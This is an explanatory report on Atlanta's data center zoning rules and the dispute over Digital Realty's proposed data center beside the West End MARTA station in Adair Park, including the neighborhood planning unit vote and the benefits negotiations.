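At the December 2 meeting, Lewis moved to "file" the ordinance and the council agreed unanimously, according to WABE and Axios' *Council shelves proposal to allow data centers in Atlanta's West End* (2024). Reports described the outcome in different words. Bunch wrote that Lewis had "tabled" the ordinance, Rough Draft Atlanta that he had dropped it, and WABE that the council "did not approve" the changes.

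In Atlanta, filing a case closes it without a decision on its merits. In one example from Holmes's August memorandums, staff recommended filing a rezoning because the applicant had withdrawn it. Westmoreland, who chaired the Zoning Committee, told Axios that Lewis would have to introduce a new ordinance to bring the idea back. "Withdrawn" is therefore the most accurate of the usual descriptions. "Tabled" suggests that the council could have returned to the same ordinance, and "not approved" suggests that it voted on whether to allow data centers.

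Lewis said his office had heard the residents' objections, but he also presented the outcome as a bargain. He told WABE that the mayor was "basically saying he's going to fix it," and he took the letter as the city's commitment to invest in the area. The letter describes projects already under way and contains no new promise of money. The unanimous vote therefore shows only that members were willing to let Lewis end the matter, and none of his seven co-sponsors had to say whether they would have voted for the exception.

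### The additions of June 2025

Dickens had also invited the council to work with city departments on a framework for data centers. On June 2, 2025, the council unanimously passed an ordinance requiring a special-use permit for every new data center in the city. NPU-B's *2025 April Agenda* (2025) lists thirteen council members as sponsors, and Lewis is not among them.

Dustin Hillis, who introduced it, said his district had learned "the hard way" what data centers do to their neighbors. The company Edged was constructing a three-building, 168 MW complex there, and a county authority had approved $32 million in tax savings for the project. Elsewhere in the city, neighbors of the QTS campus, Atlanta's largest, had complained about new transmission lines along their streets, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta expands restrictions on where data centers can be built* (2025).

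An applicant for the permit must tell the city how much water and energy the data center will use and how it will manage stormwater. The Center Square's *Atlanta the latest to hit the brakes on data centers* reported that the application must also cover the route of any transmission lines and the effect on trees, with a plan for preserving or replanting them. These rules mainly require disclosure, so a developer who reports very high water use has complied, and it is up to the council to refuse the permit or attach conditions. The permit requirement still gave the city much more control than it had where the code allowed data centers by right.

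WSB-TV reported that the ordinance as introduced also had firmer limits. A data center outside a larger planned development could have no more than 150,000 square feet per floor and had to be at least 2,000 feet from any other data center. Because the size limit applied to each floor, a four-story building could still have 600,000 square feet. Press accounts of the final vote do not mention these limits, so the council may have changed them.

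The council also banned new data centers in more than a dozen neighborhood commercial districts, including Little Five Points, East Atlanta Village, Inman Park, Kirkwood, Virginia-Highland and Westview. These districts are mostly small clusters of shops and restaurants with little room for a hyperscale data center, so the bans mainly affected smaller facilities.

The 2024 definition still applied. NPU-W was the only neighborhood body to object to the new ordinance, and it did so because the definition was so broad, according to Burkholder (2025). Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, similarly complained of "a lot of painting with a broad brush" in public debate about the industry. The permit requirement partly makes up for the definition's breadth, because the council can now judge a small data center on its own plans.

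Owners of land near transit did not get that flexibility. They could not apply for a special-use permit even for a small, well-designed building, and still had to persuade the council to change the code. In 2026 Lewis sponsored a second ordinance to change it, this time for Digital Realty's openly declared project at 713 Ralph David Abernathy Boulevard.

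## Digital Realty's plan for 713 Ralph David Abernathy Boulevard

Digital Realty, a Texas company that owns data centers and rents out space in them, wanted to buy the old film studio site in Adair Park, clean it up and put a $500 million data center there. The site covers 12 acres about two miles southwest of downtown. It is 250 feet from the West End MARTA station, according to Horgan (2026), a member of Adair Park's land use committee who opposed the project.

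The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the data center would have 282,000 square feet and a capacity of 30 MW, with about 35,000 square feet of shops beside it.

The main building has a granite front and dates from the 1880s. The Ruralist Press, a magazine printer, kept presses there and in the surrounding warehouses. AT&T later acquired the property and operated there until 2009. Printing and other industrial work polluted the site, making it a brownfield.

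Digital Realty's *Building responsibly in Atlanta’s West End* describes a two-story building with a smaller footprint than the existing one, shops along the boulevard, wide sidewalks and about 8,000 square feet of outdoor space, including a dog park. The company would enclose the backup generators and pay for the power upgrades, including a new substation. It was not asking for tax breaks. Andrew Alves, its senior vice president of acquisitions, told the newspaper that construction could start in mid-2027 and finish by early 2029.

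The company also promises 150 to 300 full-time data center staff and 50 retail jobs, which is high for a building this size. The typical data center described by Virginia's audit commission is only slightly smaller and has about 50 workers. Horgan wrote that badge records from Digital Realty suggested only about 30 full-time staff at 56 Marietta Street, the company's downtown carrier hotel. Those records might miss some people who work for tenants, but even the low end of the company's range is nearly three times what the Virginia figures suggest.

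The two sides disagree even more about water. Horgan said the data center would use 100,000 gallons a day, while Holder (2026) put the figure at 2,600 in *Southwest Atlanta data center proposal makes sense for the community*. David Holder lives in nearby Mechanicsville and has worked with data centers for more than 25 years. Both figures assume closed-loop cooling, so the difference depends on how the building releases the heat.

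Removing 30 MW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 280,000 gallons of water a day. Evaporating Holder's 2,600 gallons would remove only about 1% of the heat, so that figure is plausible only if fans release nearly all the heat into the air. Horgan's figure of 100,000 gallons would fit a building that uses evaporation for about a third of its cooling. Horgan also compared that amount to the use of 2,000 homes, but an American home typically uses around 300 gallons a day, so 100,000 gallons is closer to the use of 330 homes.

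### What the ordinance would change

The half-mile ban around MARTA stations prohibited the project, so Lewis and council member Eshé Collins revived the idea of an exception in the fall of 2025. They said they sponsored it to get public feedback, not to endorse it. Rough Draft Atlanta and Capital B Atlanta, a local news site, reported that the new ordinance had conditions, unlike the 2024 version.

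| | Digital Realty's plan | Condition in the ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 282,000 square feet, plus about 35,000 of shops | At most 350,000 square feet |
| Electricity | 30 MW | At most 100 MW |
| Retail | About 11% of the combined floor area | At least 10% |
| Cooling | Closed loop | Closed loop |

The conditions on floor area and retail fit the plan closely, but the 100 MW limit on electricity is more than three times the 30 MW the company said it needed. This helps explain why Horgan called the project hyperscale and Holder said it was not. A 30 MW building is well below the usual thresholds for hyperscale, while a 100 MW building would meet the Great Plains Institute's minimum. A limit of 40 or 50 MW would have left room for newer computers, which use more power with each generation. As written, the ordinance would let Digital Realty or a later owner fill the same building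 with much denser AI equipment.

The proposal, case Z-26-6, is a zoning text amendment, though residents and reporters often called it a rezoning. According to its official caption in the neighborhood body's April agenda (City of Atlanta, 2026), it would amend the zoning code's chapter on the Historic West End/Adair Park district "to provide an exception to a certain spacing requirement within SubArea 9." The zoning map would not change, and the site would stay in the same district with one rule relaxed.

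The "spacing requirement" is almost certainly the ban on data centers near transit. According to the American Planning Association's summary of the city's rules, *Atlanta, GA, Code of Ordinances*, some subareas of the district allow data centers, but only if they are at least 2,640 feet from a high-capacity transit stop. The amendment history in Zoneomics' copy of the chapter, *SPI-21 Historic West End/Adair Park Special Public Interest District Regulations*, shows that the 2024 transit ordinance changed the district's list of permitted uses.

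Accounts differ on how much land the exception would open. Digital Realty's project page describes it as applying "only to this specific property." Axios reported that it would allow data centers in Adair Park and the Historic West End district. Rough Draft Atlanta reported that it would let any data center developer build near MARTA stations and the Beltline.

The caption supports none of these. It limits the exception to Subarea 9, one of ten in the district, so the ban would stay in force around every other station and in the rest of the West End. Rough Draft Atlanta was right that developers other than Digital Realty could use the exception, but they could use it only inside Subarea 9.

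The company's description is too narrow, though it is the closest in practice. Subarea 9 extends beyond the site to include the restaurant and loft apartment building that Holmes mentioned in 2024. The reported conditions set a maximum size but no minimum, so the owner of a neighboring parcel could propose a smaller data center. The company would be right if a clause limited the exception to one parcel, but neither the caption nor the reported conditions include one.

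The exception would not lift the separate ban in the Beltline Overlay District. Digital Realty names only the station as an obstacle, which suggests that the site is outside the overlay district, although Horgan notes that it is in the Beltline's tax district.

Even if the council passed the ordinance, Digital Realty would still need a special-use permit, which Atlanta has required for every new data center since June 2025. The district's rules also require planning staff to approve the site plan, landscaping and exterior design. The council could impose further conditions later, including a lower limit on power, but it would have a harder time refusing the permit after changing the code specifically for this project.

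Matt Garbett, who chaired Adair Park's land use committee, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the company was racing against a rewrite of the whole zoning code, called ATL Zoning 2.0. The council was due to consider the rewrite in the summer of 2026. Garbett said the new code would not allow a data center on the site, which would make an exception "10 times more difficult."

The newspaper also reported campaign contributions to Lewis, Collins and Mayor Dickens from people connected with the redevelopment, including the site's owner, Ali Katoot, and his attorney, Hakim Hilliard. Collins said the contribution to her did not influence her sponsorship. Dickens had opposed the 2024 ordinance despite receiving contributions, so the donations are weak evidence of why anyone took a side.

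### Why the company wants to be near 56 Marietta Street

In a carrier hotel such as 56 Marietta Street, network operators rent space for their equipment and can exchange traffic directly over a short cable. Without one, data passing between two Atlanta organizations might have to travel through a third company's network or even another city. Each operator that moves in makes the building more useful to the others, so these connections tend to concentrate in a few buildings and are very hard to move.

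The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes 56 Marietta Street as one of the country's largest such connection points. Alves said the downtown carrier hotels had run out of space, and he named the Atlanta school board, the Georgia Aquarium and the city's 911 call center among their clients. The company calls the proposed building a "data exchange" and wants it to extend 56 Marietta and a second carrier hotel at 250 Williams Street.

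Garbett told Alves in an email that the difference between a data exchange and a data center was "not relevant to the rezoning matter." That is correct under Atlanta's broad definition, but the difference does matter to whether the project deserves an exception, because a warehouse of AI computers would not need a central site.

The company's executives said the project had to be near downtown, partly because of latency, the delay while data travels. The newspaper reported that even a few miles can add milliseconds, and Alves said such delays can be critical. But distance alone adds far less than a millisecond here. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in optical fiber, so the two miles (3.2 kilometers) from Adair Park to downtown take about 16 microseconds each way, or 0.032 milliseconds for a round trip.

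Light travels about 124 miles through fiber in a millisecond, which is 1,000 microseconds. Cables rarely run in a straight line, but even if the route were twice as long as the map distance, the delay would be only 32 microseconds each way. Busy or badly configured equipment can add milliseconds over any distance, and moving the building closer would not reduce that delay.

Latency is a poor argument for needing a site within two miles. A site 20 miles away would add about 160 microseconds each way, which a school board, an aquarium or a 911 caller would never notice. Some financial traders do compete over microseconds. Some databases also wait for a second site to confirm every change, so small delays add up over thousands of changes, but such databases commonly work across tens of miles.

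Cost and reliability are better arguments for a nearby site. An extension of a carrier hotel might need thousands of fiber strands, preferably along at least two separate routes so that a single digging accident cannot cut them all. Each extra mile makes those routes more expensive and more likely to be cut. Common long-range optical equipment works over about 10 kilometers (six miles) of fiber, and longer distances require more expensive models. A short distance would also make it easier for tenants with equipment in both buildings to send the same technicians to both.

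These reasons justify a location within a few miles of downtown, but not this specific site. Alves and his colleague Jordan Sadler also pointed to the site's existing power infrastructure, although the plan calls for a new substation. To prove that the project could go nowhere else, the company would have to show that no land outside the banned areas and within about six miles of fiber had both enough power and a willing seller.

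The data center planned at Centennial Yards also weakens the claim that the capacity could go nowhere else. The ban spared this project, which would extend a data center that Digital Realty already ran. Urbanize Atlanta reported that the extension would fit 300,000 square feet on a 1.08-acre lot at 10 Forsyth Street, about a block from Five Points station. Another company was developing it and might not have had room for Digital Realty's customers. But if downtown space was so valuable, a tall building on a small lot was at least one alternative to a two-story building on 12 acres.

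### Cleanup costs and what else could go there

In March 2026, a dozen neighborhood leaders wrote to the council asking whether the alternative to a data center was really "an underused 12 acres for the indefinite future" or the mixed-use development that planners had recommended. They wanted the council to understand the cleanup costs before approving anything.

Digital Realty estimated that cleaning the soil and groundwater to commercial standards would cost $20 million. Housing requires a stricter and more expensive cleanup because children may play in the soil and residents spend far more time there than office workers do. Lewis has mentioned $40 million, but nobody has released a study that supports it. Horgan put the cost at $12 million, citing only "our sources."

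Lewis told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he had never seen a council member use public money to pay for a private developer's study. But Horgan complained that residents had asked for the source of the $40 million and received no answer. An independent estimate would have cost little compared with any of these figures, and the city could have asked Digital Realty or the owner to pay for it.

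The cleanup cost matters more to a housing developer than to Digital Realty, for which $20 million is 4% of the budget. If a developer built 600 apartments on the site, or 50 per acre, a $12 million cleanup would add $20,000 to the cost of each apartment, and a $40 million cleanup would add about $67,000. The lower figure looks manageable, but the higher one might well stop the project without a public subsidy, especially if some of the apartments had to be affordable.

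Lewis also doubted that anyone could make the site safe for housing, and cited the crisis in Flint, Michigan, as a warning. Flint is a poor comparison because its lead came mainly from water pipes after the city switched to a more corrosive water source, not from building homes on polluted land. Horgan gave a better example, The Vivian, a nearby apartment complex on the site of a former battery factory. It shows that builders can turn polluted industrial land in this part of Atlanta into housing, but not that they could do so on this site at a price anyone would pay.

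Besides pollution, another objection to housing is the site's surroundings. Digital Realty points out that it borders Interstate 20, active freight tracks and MARTA's own infrastructure. Holder called it "physically cut off" and said it was hard to take the idea of housing there seriously. Noise and barriers would make the apartments less attractive. But the subarea already has a loft apartment building, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center pitch highlights divide in changing SW Atlanta neighborhoods* (2026) mentions the GE Tower apartments near the site. Many people living in such places would probably welcome a train station across the road.

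Opponents also cited a 2019 study by the Atlanta Regional Commission, the area's planning agency. Horgan wrote that the study identified the site as "a prime candidate for mixed-use residential development." The Atlanta newspaper's summary lists residential, commercial and light industrial uses. Either way, the study supports the opponents' view of what would suit the land, but a planning study does not show that a developer could make money from such a project.

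Hilliard used that gap to argue the owner's case, telling the Zoning Review Board in July that if housing were realistic, "the market has had more than a decade to represent that. It has not," according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Brittney Morton, a resident who supported the data center, told the board that nothing had changed in 40 years and that developers with enough money seldom came.

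Ten years without a housing project is real evidence, and the opponents never named a developer who was ready to build one. But the evidence would be more persuasive if Hilliard had said what price the owner wanted and how hard he had tried to find a housing developer. The owners had advertised the property as a filming location, which would not attract many apartment builders. An owner who hopes to sell to a data center company may also hold out for more than a housing developer can afford.

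The next decade may also differ from the last. Horgan listed several projects that were changing the area, including One West End, Murphy's Crossing and a Beltline connection between the Westside and Eastside trails. Land beside the station should become more valuable to housing developers if these projects succeed, but if they stall, the site could sit empty for many more years, as Morton feared.

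Garbett described the issue as "the opportunity cost of allowing this land to be developed," meaning the value of whatever the data center would prevent. At 50 apartments per acre, the site could house around a thousand people beside a rail station. Garbett replied to people who complain that MARTA doesn't go anywhere that this will stay true if the city keeps allowing "non-places" around its stations.

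Both sides can cite the zoning chapter. Its stated aims include a "pedestrian-oriented, transit-supportive neighborhood" and a mixture of homes, shops and culture, but also redeveloping underused industrial land in Adair Park in a commercially viable way and avoiding onerous requirements that might prevent redevelopment. Council member Liliana Bakhtiari nonetheless concluded that the data center did not match the city's comprehensive development plan, even with its shops and payments to the neighborhood, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlantans organize ahead of Zoning Committee vote on West End data center* (2026).

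On the whole, the opponents had the better argument about land use. A data center would probably occupy the site for decades, while leaving it empty for a few years would keep other uses possible. Their case was weakest on the cleanup, because Digital Realty was the only party offering to pay for it, and the pollution would stay in the ground while the neighborhood waited for someone else to pay.

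The two sides could also have considered splitting the site between a data center and housing. A two-story building of 317,000 square feet, including the shops, would cover about 3.6 acres. The site also needs room for a substation, access roads and open space, but a taller data center, more like the one planned on Forsyth Street, might have left several acres for housing. The housing land would have needed the stricter cleanup, and residents would have lived beside the generators. Still, this would have given the neighborhood some of what the ban was meant to protect.

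### The community benefits offer

Digital Realty also offered the neighborhoods a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises money or services to nearby residents. At a town hall on March 19, Hilliard said the company was prepared to put $5 million into a community trust. Holder described a draft that spread the money over five years and included a community advisory board, public reporting and consideration for local residents in hiring. A promise of consideration would not require an employer to hire any local residents.

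The draft was still unsigned when NPU-V voted against the project on April 13. By July the offer had risen to $10 million, according to Capital B Atlanta. The Pittsburgh Neighborhood Association, which had made its support for the ordinance conditional on an agreement, wanted $35 million. Its president, Delvin Davis, said the company took a "take it or leave it" approach and the talks stalled. Hilliard said three other groups intended to sign: the Mechanicsville Civic Association, the Peoplestown Revitalization Corporation and the Pittsburgh Collaborative.

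The $10 million is 2% of the project's cost, and the $35 million would have been 7%. One resident told Rough Draft Atlanta that $1 million a year was not worth it for about 8,000 households. That comes to $125 per household a year, which would not compensate anyone for a serious loss. But a trust could do something useful with $1 million a year if it spent it on a few things, such as home repairs or job training.

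The groups also had to agree on who would control the money. Bakhtiari wanted residents to elect a board to oversee it, with bylaws that guaranteed the amount. An elected board would help because the neighborhoods disagreed about the project, and the groups willing to sign did not necessarily represent the residents closest to it. Adair Park, where the building would stand, was not among the groups Hilliard named.

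A larger concern was whether the promises would last. Horgan wrote that Digital Realty had never signed a community benefits agreement for any of its more than 300 data centers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that such agreements typically do not transfer to a new owner, while the zoning exception would. Alex Dileo, who lives in nearby Oakland City, asked what would happen if the company withdrew after the council had changed the code, since another data center developer could then use the exception and "owe nothing" to the neighborhood.

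The agreement might not bind a later owner, because a contract normally binds only those who sign it. Holder wrote that the draft's enforcement provisions were "intended to stay with the land no matter the owner." Lawyers can try to achieve this by recording a covenant, a promise attached to the property that passes to later buyers. Courts fairly readily enforce covenants on land use, but a promise to pay money to a neighborhood trust is easier to challenge.

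Digital Realty also did not own the site. A covenant generally needs the signature of whoever owns the land, so if the company signed alone and then decided not to buy, Katoot would keep the zoning exception and owe the neighborhoods nothing. To prevent that, Katoot would have had to sign as well, or the council could have made the exception expire if Digital Realty did not buy the site.

The simplest protection would have been for Digital Realty to put the full $10 million into the trust before construction started, so that no later owner could refuse to pay. The company would understandably not want to pay before it had permission to build, but it could have placed the money with a third party, who would release it to the trust once the city issued the permits. Hiring and public reporting would still have depended on a contract that someone had to enforce for years.

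## The Neighborhood Planning Unit V vote of April 13, 2026

On April 13, 2026, members of Neighborhood Planning Unit V (NPU-V), which covers Adair Park, Capitol Gateway, Mechanicsville, Peoplestown, Pittsburgh and Summerhill, voted 105 to 87 against the ordinance. At the time, Digital Realty had not signed a benefits agreement with anyone. The vote was advisory, so its influence on the city council depended on who had voted and how the council usually treats such advice.

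### How the planning units work

Atlanta created its neighborhood planning units in 1974, under Mayor Maynard Jackson, to give residents a say in the city's development. *Recommendations* (2021), a review of the system by the nonprofit Center for Civic Innovation, cites a 1979 ordinance, still in the city code in 2021, that describes the units' purpose as letting citizens formally contribute to the city's comprehensive plan. The units also advise on rezonings, new businesses and other local matters.

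Atlanta's city code defines a "resident" of a neighborhood planning unit as any adult whose main home is in the area, or any organization that owns property or does business there. Each resident has one vote. A landlord, a church or a shop can therefore vote, and so could the owner of the film studio site, unless a unit's conflict-of-interest rules prevented it.

Each unit writes its own bylaws, and voting rules vary widely. On the east side of the city, NPU-W's *2026 Neighborhood Planning Unit W Bylaws* (2026) let residents vote only if they have attended two general meetings in the previous 12 months, and require organizations to have existed for at least six months. Such rules make it harder to pack a meeting with newly recruited supporters, but they also exclude a resident who first hears of a project a few weeks before the vote. Donovan Dodds, who chaired NPU-R, told Capital B that in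 some other units each neighborhood elects one person to vote for it. Reporters did not mention which attendance rules NPU-V applied on April 13.

Even without an attendance rule, attendees at these meetings don't reflect the area's population. Amir Farokhi, then a council member, complained in WABE's *Zoning changes return to Atlanta City Council as majority of neighborhoods vote* that renters, immigrants and people with several jobs rarely attend enough evening meetings to qualify. Capital B reported that evening shifts, child care and physical disability keep many Black residents away in particular. Online meetings have helped, and total attendance rose 51% between 2019 and 2022.

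In NPU-V, 192 people or organizations voted. One resident had put the number of households in the area at about 8,000, or roughly 42 for every vote, so neither side could fairly claim to speak for most residents.

A neighborhood planning unit's vote is not binding, but the Zoning Review Board considers it, according to the City of Atlanta's *Zoning Review Board (ZRB)*. Axios reported in *Atlanta's once-innovative system for citizen engagement faces big changes* (2021) that some units had become a formality for developers, partly because members lack the time or training to push back. The city had 18 staff members for neighborhood planning in 1976 and four on its NPU team in 2021.

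### How often the council overrules a unit

The council "rarely bucks" the units' recommendations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The newspaper did not say how often the council goes against them, and neither did the Center for Civic Innovation, although it had collected the recommendations and the final outcomes for its review.

A high rate of agreement between the council and the units would not prove that the council defers to them when it disagrees. Many of the votes concern routine matters that the council would have approved without any advice. A developer who loses a unit's vote may also change or drop the plan before the council decides.

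The best-known recent exception is Amsterdam Walk, an 11-acre shopping center near the Beltline and Piedmont Park. Portman Holdings, an Atlanta developer, wanted to replace it with up to 1,100 apartments, while the existing zoning allowed 330. NPU-F voted 77% against the plan in 2024. Other city boards recommended denial or made no recommendation, and Alex Wan, the district's council member, also opposed it. In April 2025 the council approved the rezoning 8 to 6, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

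Charlie Kaften, a leading opponent, told Rough Draft Atlanta (2025) that the message of the vote was "that the NPU system is dead." One narrow vote doesn't support so strong a conclusion, but the case shows that even a lopsided result and the local council member's opposition may not be enough.

It also suggests that two council members involved in the Adair Park dispute do not regard a planning unit's vote as final. Six members voted no and Eshé Collins was absent, so the other eight of the council's 15 members must have voted yes. They included Antonio Lewis, the sponsor of the data center exception, and Jason Dozier, its best-known critic on the council.

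Still, Amsterdam Walk is a poor guide to what the council would do for Digital Realty. Portman was offering housing beside the Beltline, including at least 220 apartments at below-market rents, which is the kind of development the data center bans were meant to protect. A council member could therefore overrule NPU-F without departing from city policy, but overruling NPU-V would also mean going against the council's own bans. However, only 55% of the votes in NPU-V were against the ordinance, so a member who wanted to approve it could point to a divided community.

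### The meeting and the count

NPU-V met on a Monday evening in Georgia State University's basketball arena, and more than 200 people attended. The three-hour meeting ran an hour past its planned 9 p.m. end, and people shouted, cheered and laughed, according to Capital B.

The vote was 105 to 87 against the change, so the result would have flipped if ten opponents had voted the other way. People often mistake the attendance figure for the number of opponents and say that more than 200 people opposed the project. Nedra Rhone, whose column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution urged the council to reject the project, correctly wrote that more than 200 residents had come "to debate" it.

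Donald Shockey, who chaired NPU-V's land use committee, argued that homes and shops would suit the station better. He also appears to have made the remark about the land's "opportunity cost". An early version of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's report attributed it to Matt Garbett of Adair Park, but a later version names Shockey. Regina Agoruah, who lives in Peoplestown, worried that the building's power and water demand would further strain infrastructure in historic Black neighborhoods.

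David Holder, chair of the Mechanicsville association, spoke in favor and cited the jobs and tax revenue. "The community is in support of it," he said. But his association had supported the ordinance only on condition that the company sign a community benefits agreement. The Pittsburgh association had set the same condition.

| Group | Area | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Adair Park Today | The site's own neighborhood | Against, 81 to 18 |
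| Peoplestown and Summerhill associations | NPU-V | Against |
| Pittsburgh and Mechanicsville associations | NPU-V | In favor, with a benefits agreement |
| NPU-S, NPU-T and NPU-X | Neighboring units | Against |
| Atlanta Planning Advisory Board | Representatives of all 25 units | Against |

The vote count is harder to interpret because Pittsburgh's support was conditional on a signed agreement. None had been signed by April 13, so a resident who shared Pittsburgh's position could reasonably have voted either way. Tyrone Clements, an NPU-V member, told the meeting that a yes vote would give the company "a blank check." Horgan wrote that such agreements typically take a year or more to complete, so the condition could hardly have been met before the vote.

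A planning unit can recommend approval with conditions, as one did for the 2024 bans. If NPU-V had voted on whether to support the exception on the condition that Digital Realty sign an agreement, some opponents might have voted yes. The council would also have learned more about what the neighborhoods wanted.

After the count, the chair, Caitlin Barringer, reminded the crowd that "we are only a recommending body." Yosef Reid, a resident of the Pittsburgh neighborhood who had voted for the project, accepted the loss, telling Capital B that democracy was "not pretty, but it usually prevails, and it's usually correct."

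### Whose view should count

Adair Park, where the site is located, was far more opposed to the ordinance than the planning unit as a whole. Drew Owen, president of Adair Park Today, told Atlanta Community Press Collective that a record number of residents came to the association's meeting, where 82% voted against it. Owen feared that other data center companies would ask the council for the same treatment, and said an exception would show that elected officials were not willing "to actually commit to a vision."

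Horgan, another Adair Park resident, described 105 to 87 as the result of "our meeting," which could easily lead a reader to think Adair Park itself had split almost evenly. The reported count does not divide the votes by neighborhood, but the association's result suggests that without Adair Park the vote would have been closer and might have gone the other way.

Supporters argued that Adair Park should not have the only say. Collins said the site was also "a stone's throw away from Mechanicsville and Pittsburgh." Holder said residents of the GE Tower apartments, the densest housing near the site, would feel the effects every day. That was a good reason to ask them. Holder also claimed that they supported the project, but a count of their views would have made this more convincing.

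Delvin Davis, president of the Pittsburgh Neighborhood Association, said Digital Realty had concentrated on Adair Park in 2024 and turned to the other neighborhoods only after that year's ordinance failed. The wider outreach was useful to residents whatever its motive, and it may have corrected an unfair process, since Pittsburgh and Mechanicsville would live with the building too. It was also what a company would do if it had lost in one neighborhood and hoped for a friendlier audience in the next.

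Opponents looked for support outside the planning unit. Owen listed the West End, Oakland City and Capitol View neighborhoods, along with NPU-T. The group Southwest Atlanta Residents Mobilize gathered more than 2,000 petition signatures. Johnny Floyd, a former president of the Pittsburgh association, objected that unrelated opposition from outside NPU-V diluted the opinions of the people most affected.

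Floyd's objection has some force against the petition, because signing takes little effort and signers may live miles away. It has much less force against NPU-T, which includes the West End, where many people live within walking distance of the studio site.

The right area to consult also depends on the effect. Noise and construction traffic matter most to those next door. The loss of housing beside a station affects people across the city who might have moved there, but they could vote on April 13 only if they already lived or did business in NPU-V. An exception to a citywide policy is a fair concern for the Atlanta Planning Advisory Board, even if few of its members would ever see the building.

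Most ways of deciding whom to consult led to the same result, since Adair Park, NPU-V and the neighboring units all opposed the exception. If NPU-V had given each of the five associations one vote, the ordinance would have lost 3 to 2, or tied if Capitol Gateway, the sixth neighborhood, had voted yes. The supporters had a fair argument for consulting more widely, but doing so did not produce a majority for the project.

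### Race and gentrification

Formerly enslaved people founded the Pittsburgh neighborhood, while Adair Park was mostly white until white residents left in the mid-twentieth century. The Beltline has since gentrified the whole area, though some neighborhoods more than others.

Lewis told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that some longtime residents of historically Black neighborhoods were more likely to support the investment because the city had overlooked them for generations. Davis told Capital B that "legacy residents," who had lived there since before the area began to gentrify, had always known the site as "a dead zone" and finally saw a chance for tax revenue and a place they could use. Mayor Dickens had opposed the exception in 2024, warning that data centers create dead zones near transit. He was comparing the data center with the homes and shops the city hoped for rather than, as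 Davis did, with the empty building that was there.

Lewis's account fits the votes in Pittsburgh and Mechanicsville, but Peoplestown's association voted against the ordinance. Horgan described the opponents as a coalition of Black and white residents, homeowners and renters, newcomers and legacy neighbors. He was one of them, so he had a reason to present the group as broad. Nobody reported the vote by race or length of residence, so it is hard to tell how much either explains the split.

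Residents who feared gentrification also had no obvious side to take. A data center brings no wealthier neighbors and might do little to raise rents, but it also adds no affordable apartments, which would help longtime renters stay. Kimberly Scott, director of the social justice group Georgia WAND, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that city studies had already found that neighbors wanted fresh food, shops and housing. "We haven't seen it," Scott said. Residents could take that as a reason to oppose the data center and insist on those things, or to support it and stop waiting for them.

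### The columns for and against

The Atlanta newspaper published columns on both sides. Horgan and Holder disagreed about almost every fact of the project, but both wanted an enforceable benefits agreement. They differed on whether it should come before city approval. Horgan objected to granting an exception before the community had seen "a single binding commitment." Holder wanted the city to approve the zoning change so the project could move forward, with residents helping to negotiate its terms.

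Horgan's order would have preserved the neighborhoods' bargaining power. Holder's stronger point was that such opportunities are rare. He described a private company willing to take on difficult land and work with local technical colleges to train residents for the jobs. If the neighborhoods bargained for too long, the company could leave.

Reid (2026) was more conciliatory in *After local data center vote, Atlanta has a chance to get development*. He accepted that opponents had legitimate concerns about noise and energy, and called the vote a "signal" that residents wanted development that included them. He expected AI to make the economy more productive with fewer workers, and asked how people would share in the new wealth. His suggestions included job training, community investment funds and using data centers' waste heat to benefit nearby neighborhoods.

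Reusing waste heat is an interesting idea, but Atlanta needs little heating for much of the year, and somebody would have to pay for the pipes. The larger gap in Reid's argument is that it doesn't address location. He wrote that the question was whether data centers would create opportunity where they were built, not whether they would be built. Atlanta's bans concerned whether they should be built beside a train station, and nearly everything Reid proposed could accompany a data center somewhere else.

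Rhone argued that the community had spoken and that the council should "hold the line." She called for skepticism about the benefits offer and cited a state audit of Georgia's tax exemption for data center equipment. The audit put the program's net cost at $17 million in 2018 and projected $780 million for 2030. These figures are serious evidence against the state's policy but weaker evidence against this building, because Digital Realty said it was not seeking tax breaks for it. An 18-vote margin is also thin support for the column's treatment of the vote as the will of the people.

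Her best argument was that the council should be consistent. It had adopted the bans only two years earlier, and companies and residents would both notice if it dropped them the first time the developer of a large project asked.

### The sponsors

Lewis and Collins's claim that they revived the exception only to get public feedback has some merit. An ordinance starts a formal review with a planning unit vote and a public hearing, while a town hall meeting produces only comments. But an ordinance can also pass, and Digital Realty's request could not have reached the council without a sponsor, so Lewis and Collins helped the company considerably, whatever they thought of the building.

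Lewis also sounded like a supporter of the project, which is hard to reconcile with a neutral request for feedback. He praised Digital Realty to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution for meeting with neighborhood groups, and he doubted that housing on the site could ever be safe.

Campaign contributions from people connected with the site added to the suspicion, although the newspaper did not give the amounts or suggest that anyone had broken the law. Collins's denial that the money influenced her is hard to check, but a council member could have avoided the appearance of a conflict by returning it or leaving the sponsorship to someone who had not received any.

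Collins had made a clearer commitment than Lewis. Before the vote, she said, "If the community doesn't want it, I'm not going to push this." She promised that if residents did want it, she would make sure the company kept its word to them. At the April 13 meeting, she repeated that the council was waiting for residents' feedback.

Within hours of the vote, a resident pressed Collins on her promise, posting in a private Facebook group for Adair Park that the community's position was now clear and that she should withdraw her sponsorship. Collins replied that she had been "very clear on that point" and added, "Please stay tuned!" Davis told Capital B that he would be shocked if the ordinance passed without her support.

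On April 27, two weeks after the vote, Collins removed her name from the ordinance. According to Horgan, she stressed that this did not mean she opposed it. Horgan urged both council members to withdraw their support entirely. Collins had kept her promise, which was only that she would not push the project. Residents who had expected her to follow the community could still feel let down, because she remained free to vote yes.

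Lewis did not withdraw, and by July he was the only sponsor, Capital B Atlanta reported.

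## The city's review after the neighborhood vote

By early December 2026, nearly eight months after NPU-V's 105 to 87 vote, the Atlanta City Council had not decided whether to allow Digital Realty's data center in Adair Park. The ordinance had gone through planning staff and the Zoning Review Board, but the council's Zoning Committee put it on hold on July 13, and no later vote has been reported.

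### Staff in favor, the board against

The Zoning Review Board held its hearing on July 9. City planning staff recommended approval, but the board voted to recommend denial, Capital B Atlanta reported.

In a December 2024 letter, Mayor Dickens wrote that staff, NPU-T and the board had recommended denying the 2024 version, and that he stood "alongside them." In 2026, staff did not recommend denial.

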